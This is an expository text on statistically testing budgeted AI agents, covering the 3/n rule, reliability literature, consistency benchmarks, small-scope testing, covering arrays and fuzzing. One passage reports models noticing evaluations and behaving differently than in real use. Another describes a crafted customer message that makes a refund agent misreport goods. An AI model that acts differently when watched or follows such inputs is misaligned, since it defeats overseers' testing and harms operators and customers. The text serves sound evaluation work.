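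However, gas does not make a program correct. In June 2016, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's program paid out money before it updated the balance, so the attacker could request another payment while the first was still in progress. The attack stayed within the gas limits. To prevent the theft, the program needed to update the balance before each payment.

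## Testing a budgeted agent and what a clean record shows

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could know that a circuit in his university's computer multiplied correctly. The circuit took two 27-bit integers, so there were 2^54, or about 1.8 × 10^16, possible pairs of inputs. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. This was one of the first clear statements that a finite device can have far too many cases to test, a problem that budgets don't remove. The refund agent has fewer cases, with 10^13 full-length runs, but each run takes much longer than a multiplication.

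Faster hardware has not solved the problem. A processor core that multiplies once per nanosecond could test Dijkstra's circuit in about seven months, and a thousand cores could do it in five hours. But current processors multiply 64-bit integers, which form 2^128 pairs. At 10^18 multiplications a second, testing them all would take about 10 trillion years.

Dijkstra pointed out that the circuit would perform practically none of its possible multiplications in its lifetime. Every one still had to be right, because nobody knew which ones users would need. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the device's internal structure. The proof about the refund harness does this by relying on the guard. Nobody can yet use the structure of a large language model in the same way, so if a property depends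 on the model's output, the operator has to sample its behavior.

### The 3/n rule

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, this chance drops below 5 percent at 29,956 runs. In general, it reaches 5 percent at

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Turned around, n clean runs put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To show a rate below one in a million, an operator needs about three million clean runs. At 10 cents a run, that costs $300,000, compared with $3,000 for one in 10,000.

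The 95 percent refers to how often the method gives a correct limit, not to the probability that this agent's failure rate is below it. If the true rate were one in 10,000 or higher, a clean record of 29,956 runs would occur at most 5 percent of the time. If one run fails, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the operator needs about 47,400 runs to support the same claim. The old count doesn't carry over after the fault is repaired, because those runs didn't test the repaired agent.

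The rule also assumes that each run is a new case drawn from the agent's real work. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between repeated attempts at one task from variation between tasks. An operator who runs 30 test orders 1,000 times each has 30,000 runs but covers only 30 orders. If a fault affects 1 percent of real orders, there is a 74 percent chance that none of the 30 has it.

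### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot establish the failure rates that engineers want for aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, uses a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

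They also considered whether testers could fix bugs as they found them and then extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that gets one input a month needs only 16 days of testing to meet the same target. Agents partly fit this description, because an operator can run thousands of copies in parallel, whereas testers of aircraft computers could rarely afford more than ten. But for a failure rate of one in a billion runs, the 3/n rule requires three billion clean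 runs, which would cost $300 million at 10 cents each.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no other knowledge of the system, they calculated that the chance of surviving a further period t after a clean period t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 30,000 clean runs, there is only an even chance that the next 30,000 will also be clean. This is consistent with the 3/n rule, under which the expected number of failures in the next 30,000 runs could be as high as three.

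Littlewood and Strigini found that a tester usually gains little by starting instead from prior evidence, such as a developer's record with similar products. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, the estimated chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successful agents the eleventh still has an estimated one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

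According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Failure per step and failure per run

A step budget makes a modest reliability target easier to meet. If each step fails with probability q, independently of the others, a run of T steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^T. If q is 0.1 percent, a 100-step run fails 9.5 percent of the time and a 10-step run fails 1 percent of the time.

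A shorter limit lowers the chance of failure only if it reduces the total number of steps. If the operator splits the same 100 steps into ten runs of ten, the chance that at least one run fails is again 9.5 percent. Splitting the work still helps if each run starts fresh, because a mistake in one run then can't affect the next.

The chance that a run fails is at most the sum of the chances that each of its steps fails, even when the steps depend on one another, as they do in real runs. If each step has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, a 100-step run fails at most 10 percent of the time. This bound is only as reliable as the 0.1 percent figure, which has to hold for late steps as well as early ones.

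Several measurements suggest that risk changes during a run. If errors were independent, an agent that gets 99 percent of steps right would complete fewer than half of its 69-step tasks without an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this calculation only as a baseline. It cites results for the coding agent SWE-agent with GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 percent of short tasks but only 22.2 percent of tasks about four times as long, compared with the 33.0 percent expected if errors were independent. The paper attributes such gaps to agents persisting in an early mistake. Across its ten models, however, the average fell from 76.3 percent to 50.5 percent, which is better than the roughly 34 percent expected from independent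 errors.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant failure rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measuring task length by how long a human takes. In 2026 he concluded instead that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curves he relied on cannot support this conclusion. If half of all tasks carry a 10 percent risk of failure at each step and the other half 1 percent, the average risk starts at 5.5 percent. After 50 steps, almost all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, so the average falls to 1.1 percent even though no task has become safer.

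Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. An agent that succeeds half the time on equally hard tasks will succeed twice in a row on a quarter of them. If half the tasks are easy and half impossible, it will succeed twice on half of them. Zhao applied this to records from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In the older of two data releases, the runs of five leading models were evidence against a constant or falling risk. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Both results also assume that a long task behaves like a short one continued.

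An operator choosing a step limit can avoid this dispute by recording the step at which each failure occurs. If most failures occur late, a lower limit prevents more of them than the formula predicts. If most occur in the first few steps, lowering the limit from 100 to 10 will prevent few of them.

### How consistently agents repeat a success

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking. After each run, a program compared the final state of the databases with the state the task required.

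| Model | Average over single runs | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | – | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | – | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% |

If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only 0.03 percent of them. It did so on 241 tasks, so its failures were concentrated on the rest. This helps an operator who can identify the reliable tasks and limit the agent to them. But 20 clean runs of a task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

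Many of the failed runs ended normally after valid commands, with no error message. An operator who counts only crashes and rejected commands would record these runs as successes.

The most accurate model isn't always the most consistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents on unfamiliar software. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4 percent. Over five runs per task, Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and in all five runs on nine. GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 tasks and in all five runs on 15. An operator who can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Opus 5.5, while one who needs every attempt to succeed would prefer GPT-6 Astra. But five successes are weak evidence about any one task, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent.

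Benchmarks that run each task once cannot show how results differ between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them every time.

### Tests that differ from real use

The 3/n rule applies only to inputs like those in the test. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor divided some numbers wrongly because a table in the chip lacked five entries. Intel estimated that the error affected one in nine billion random divisions, and that a typical user would encounter it once every 27,000 years. IBM made different assumptions about the numbers people enter in spreadsheets and estimated once every 24 days.

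Agents can perform much worse in an untidy workplace than in a tidy test. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared clean versions of tasks with versions that had added hazards. The five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9 to 46.3 percent. The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra moving from fifth place to first. An operator who relied on a clean record from the clean tasks would therefore have misjudged both the failure rate and which model to choose.

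The model may also notice that it is being tested. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models get better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and artificial data as they become more capable, so the next generation may easily recognize a test that seemed realistic to the last one. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the results don't show how it behaves in normal use.

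The direction of the error is hard to guess. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the evaluation itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. They were less reliable for estimating a failure rate, which the 3/n rule needs.

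The rule does not hold against attackers, because they choose their inputs. If one customer message in ten million makes the refund agent misreport a worn coat as faulty, 30,000 ordinary runs have a 99.7 percent chance of containing no such message. An attacker who finds the wording can use it every time. To stop attackers, the operator needs a guard in the harness with a proof that covers every message.

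A clean record applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools and budget. A higher step limit lets the agent take actions it never reached in the tests, and a provider may update a model without changing its name. Where the provider offers dated versions, the operator should use one and repeat the tests before moving to the next. Littlewood and Strigini similarly warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that testers must run the repaired system for a long time to be confident that it hasn't.

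### The small-scope hypothesis

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults, but testers can often do better by choosing their cases. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, based his design-checking tools on the small-scope hypothesis, the idea that most faults show up in some small case. Testers can then try every small case instead of sampling large ones.

Failures in real software give the idea considerable support. In 2014, Ding Yuan and colleagues studied 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems, which often run on hundreds of machines. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98 percent of the failures.

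The refund agent fits the pattern, because paying twice on one approval takes three steps and the harness allows only 20³, or 8,000, three-step runs. At 1,000 runs a second, a program that stands in for the model and the tools could try them all in eight seconds, while trying all the ten-step runs would take 325 years.

The hypothesis fails for faults that depend on size. A coding agent may follow an instruction until the context window fills and the harness's summary omits it. A run too short to fill the window can't reveal this fault, but testers can sometimes expose it in a short run by shrinking the limit, for example to a window of 5,000 tokens.

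In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) construct extreme examples using small controllers that move around an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. One controller correctly adds every pair of binary numbers of up to three digits, with exactly the same moves as a correct controller, but stops too early on some longer numbers. It has only 14 states, compared with 11 for the correct controller, so a fault of this kind doesn't require a complicated program.

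They also prove that no algorithm can calculate, for any two such controllers, an input length up to which testing is enough. The obstacle is the halting problem, as it was for the agent that simulates a Turing machine for n steps and pays a refund if the machine has halted. Two controllers could run that same simulation and differ only in what they write if the machine has halted. Testing them up to a sufficient length would then show whether the machine ever halts.

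Budgets remove this obstacle. A controller limited to T steps never gets more than T cells from its starting point, so longer inputs need no tests. A second limit applies to controllers with no outside memory, because two finite automata with m and n states that agree on every input shorter than m + n symbols agree on all inputs. Testing every input within these limits is sufficient but can be impractical, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length.

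Papazov and colleagues went beyond testing and examined the inner workings of their controllers, as Dijkstra recommended. One controller, trained on additions of at most three digits, correctly added 5,000-digit numbers, which takes about 50 million moves. Even that result could not establish that it was correct for all lengths, so they extracted a small finite automaton from the controller and proved that the automaton adds correctly at every length. The proof applies to the neural controller only if the automaton describes it on every input, an assumption they supported with tests. Their task was also far smaller than checking a language model, because even the correct controller for binary multiplication has only 32 states.

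### Covering arrays

Many faults depend on a combination of settings. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, but a set of 13 well-chosen tests, called a covering array, can include every combination of values for any three settings. So few tests are enough because each one covers 120 three-setting combinations.

Evidence for the method comes from a 2004 study in which Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared failure records for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One setting or a pair of settings was enough to trigger between 70 and 97 percent of the failures, depending on the system, and no failure required more than six settings.

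For the refund agent's harness, the ten steps can serve as the settings, each with 20 possible command-result pairs. Covering every combination of these pairs at any two steps takes at least 400 runs, and a standard construction uses 529. Covering every combination at any three steps takes between 8,000 and 12,167 runs. The larger array always includes a run with an approval at step 2, a refund at step 5 and another refund at step 9, which tests limited to three-step runs leave out. An array that covers only two steps at a time might miss this double refund, because the fault needs three events.

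These arrays test the harness, with a script in place of the model. When the real model chooses the commands, testers control only its surroundings, such as the tool results, the language of the request or the version of the prompt. One run per combination proves little because the model samples its answers. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent for each of 13 combinations takes 299 clean runs per combination, or 3,887 in total. Free text has no short list of values to combine, so testers must group messages into categories and hope that the model treats all messages in a category alike.

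### Coverage-guided search

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few inputs and changes them at random. Whenever a change makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps the new input and builds on it. In 2014, Michał Zalewski ran his fuzzer AFL on an image-processing program, starting from a file that contained only the word "hello", and AFL eventually produced valid JPEG images. By May 2025, Google's OSS-Fuzz service had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 open-source projects.

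Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk found in 2020 that fuzzing with twice as many machines finds the same faults in half the time, but that finding new faults at a steady rate takes exponentially more machines. A fuzzing run that finds no faults can't be used to estimate the failure rate in real use, because its inputs are not a random sample of that use.

The method works well on a harness. Testers could set the fuzzer to keep every run that reaches a new combination of order status, approval and step count, and it would gradually cover the refund agent's 420 reachable records. A transformer executes essentially the same code for every text, so the method works poorly on a language model. Researchers have tried counting which artificial neurons an input activates instead of which code it runs, but Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that increasing this count led to tests that revealed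 fewer defects.

Developers now also use AI agents to search for failures in other models. OpenAI does this alongside fixed tests and monitoring of real use. An agent can read the model's replies and adjust its next attempt, which gives it more information than a count of executed code. When it finds a failing run, the operator can often add a rule to the harness that blocks the harmful command, and check that rule for every run.
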